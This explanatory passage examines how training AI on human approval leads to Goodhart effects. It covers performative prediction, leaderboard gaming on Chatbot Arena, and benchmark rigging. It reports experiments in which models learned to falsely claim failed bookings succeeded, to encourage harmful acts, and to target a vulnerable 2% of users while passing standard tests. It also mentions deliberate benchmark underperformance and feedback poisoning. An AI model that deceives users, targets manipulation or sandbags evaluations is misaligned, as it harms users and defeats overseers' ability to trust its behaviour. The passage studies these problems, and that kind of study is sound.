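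In one setting, the model tried to book trips for users, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two of these users on average, and 13% of such samples would include none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

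Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's test scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer than it was. The other safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips instead. Similarly, when government employment offices changed how they judged staff, they replaced one distortion with another.

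Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and Williams and colleagues did not test their models on people. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give this kind of feedback. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, in which training on feedback led models to mislead people about facts and code. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

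When some users prefer validation and others prefer candour, the model's best strategy for winning approval depends on whether it can tell them apart. If 20% of users rate validation 5 points above candour and the other 80% rate it 1 point below, a model that can't distinguish them gains an average of 0.2 points by validating everyone instead of being candid with everyone. A model that can distinguish them gains an average of 1 point by validating only the 20%. Hiding users' traits from the model therefore prevents it from targeting its flattery, but can lead it to flatter people who prefer candour.

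*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines this question for models trained to satisfy users who describe their own conduct. It separates how readily a model sides with users in general from how well it distinguishes users who are at fault from those who are not. Similarly, where a baseball umpire draws the edge of the strike zone is separate from how sharply the umpire sees that edge. The paper's title suggests a change in how readily the model sides with users in general.

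Users can also manipulate the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model give false information to everyone.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Developers often retrain models on new feedback from people who have been using the previous version, which may have changed what they do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on a population it influences. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

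Suppose people's behaviour averages 10 + 0.5*θ* when the deployed prediction is *θ*. If the developer starts by predicting 0, the average is 10. The developer then retrains the model to predict 10, and the average rises to 15. When the model is retrained to predict 15, the average rises to 17.5. The process settles at 20, where the prediction matches the average.

The developer would see the error shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and could reasonably conclude that the model was improving. The final prediction is accurate, but the predictions have also doubled the population's average from 10 to 20. If that average measured customers' debts or workers' injuries, the predictions would have done a great deal of harm while becoming more accurate.

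Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction like 20 "performatively stable", meaning that retraining no longer changes it. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*L*

where *ε* limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The other two terms describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions: *γ* is its smallest curvature and *L* is the fastest its slope can change. For squared error in the example, the condition means that people must move by less than one unit for each unit of change in the prediction. They move by half a unit, so the process settles. If they moved by 1.2 units, the averages would be 10, 22 and 36.4, and would keep growing.

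Some prediction systems never settle because people do the opposite of what the system predicts. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it, and if the app then predicts a jam, they may stay away. In that case, an app that repeated the last outcome as its next prediction would be wrong every time.

More recent work suggests that stability also depends on how the developer updates the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously from new data reaches stability no matter how the population responds.

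*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable prediction can be far from the one with the lowest error, and develops ways to minimize the error directly. Doing so can be worse for the people involved. For example, suppose an applicant's chance of default is 0.6 + 0.2*q* when the bank predicts a chance of *q*. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches the chance of default it produces. But the bank gets a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, by predicting 83%. The exaggerated prediction raises the actual chance of default to 77%, and an outcome is easier to predict when it is closer to certain.

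### Laboratories on a leaderboard

AI laboratories also compete for human approval. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). The site scores each model from these votes and publishes a ranking. This puts the laboratories in much the same position as law schools ranked by U.S. News.

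*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the standard scale for such rankings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against the lower-ranked model.

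The researchers confirmed the advantage by submitting models to the site themselves. It appeared even when the versions were identical, because scores vary by chance. If ten equally good versions get scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest score will average about 31 points above the true value. This is another case of best-of-*n* selection, with a company choosing among models instead of answers.

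A company can also submit a model designed to appeal to voters. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports that before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena and entered an experimental one tuned for conversation. The experimental model differed substantially from the one released to the public, so people could learn little from the votes about the model available to them.

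Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they use leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but still treated them as a rough guide, much as law school deans did with U.S. News. The three who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their work with the best models. One researcher said reviewers had asked why a study did not use a larger model, though the university could not afford the computing power.

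The rankings had less influence on the others. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. A high rank is less likely to become self-fulfilling if users rely on colleagues' advice, unless that advice is itself based on the leaderboard. The interviewees were students and postdoctoral researchers, so their answers show how some people use rankings but not how the ranked companies react to them.

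All eight favored rankings based on votes over fixed tests, or benchmarks, partly because a developer can train a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of this cheating it would take to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task's questions would put a model at the top for that task. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, a typical model would have to cheat on 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores, and on 22 if it used the average share of other models beaten on each task. The organizers could therefore make cheating much harder by changing the ranking method, without writing new questions.

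*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, argues that benchmarks also help shape AI because developers train and adjust their models with them in mind. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and so face extra duties. A company that wants to avoid those duties has a reason to make its model score badly, and the review cites research showing that developers can do this.

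### How far the comparison with workers holds

A model trained for approval can behave much like a worker paid by a score. The call-centre agent Bahala steered customers towards saying "perfect", and the booking assistant told users that they had a ticket. Bahala knew about the score and decided how to respond, whereas training makes high-scoring answers more likely even if the model has no information about the score.

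Best-of-*n* selection shows the difference between reactivity and Goodhart's law most clearly. It doesn't change the model, yet the chosen answers still get worse once *n* passes the point where their quality peaks. Reactivity, which means people changing because someone is measuring them, cannot explain this decline, but Goodhart's law can because it requires only that somebody select for a proxy.

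It is harder to say whether a trained model deliberately pursues approval. Williams and colleagues had some of their models reason in writing before answering. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when they planned to deceive the user. This could be evidence of a strategy, but training may also have taught the models to produce excuses for whatever earned high ratings. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

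Workers also have aims that their employer did not give them. Many of the fundraising callers stayed honest, perhaps out of conscience, when checks on their pledges seemed to stop. A model's earlier training can restrain it in a similar way, but further training can remove that restraint. In most of the settings Williams and colleagues used, Llama began with almost no harmful behaviour but developed it within a few rounds of training. Developers can penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues this worked no better than stopping training sooner.

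The law schools could also object to their ranking, and their boycott got the formula changed. A model in training has no comparable way to bargain over its reward, so people have to raise the objections. OpenAI's testers raised concerns about GPT-4o, but the company overruled them and changed course only after the release. Giving testers the power to delay a release would partly make up for the model's inability to object.

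In other respects, models are easier to correct than workers. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas an employer who drops a bad performance measure can't make staff forget the habits they learned under it. But errors in a model can affect far more people at once. Tricks for raising the rate at Amazon passed from one warehouse worker to another, while a single update to GPT-4o changed the answers that hundreds of millions of people received.

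The people who give the ratings may be the closest parallel, because they change too. Paid raters respond to time limits and bonuses, and users respond to the model itself. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which three weeks of talking to a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. If these users also came to prefer more agreeable answers, retraining on their ratings would produce a more sycophantic model, as in the example that climbed from 10 to 20.

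Other users react against flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed it and stopped having conversations with the AI, using it only for practical tasks. If such users also stop rating the model, they could mislead its developer in a different way. Suppose 1,000 users rate a flattering model and half approve. If half of the critics then stop rating it, approval rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer could catch this by regularly surveying the same users, including those who have stopped giving ratings.
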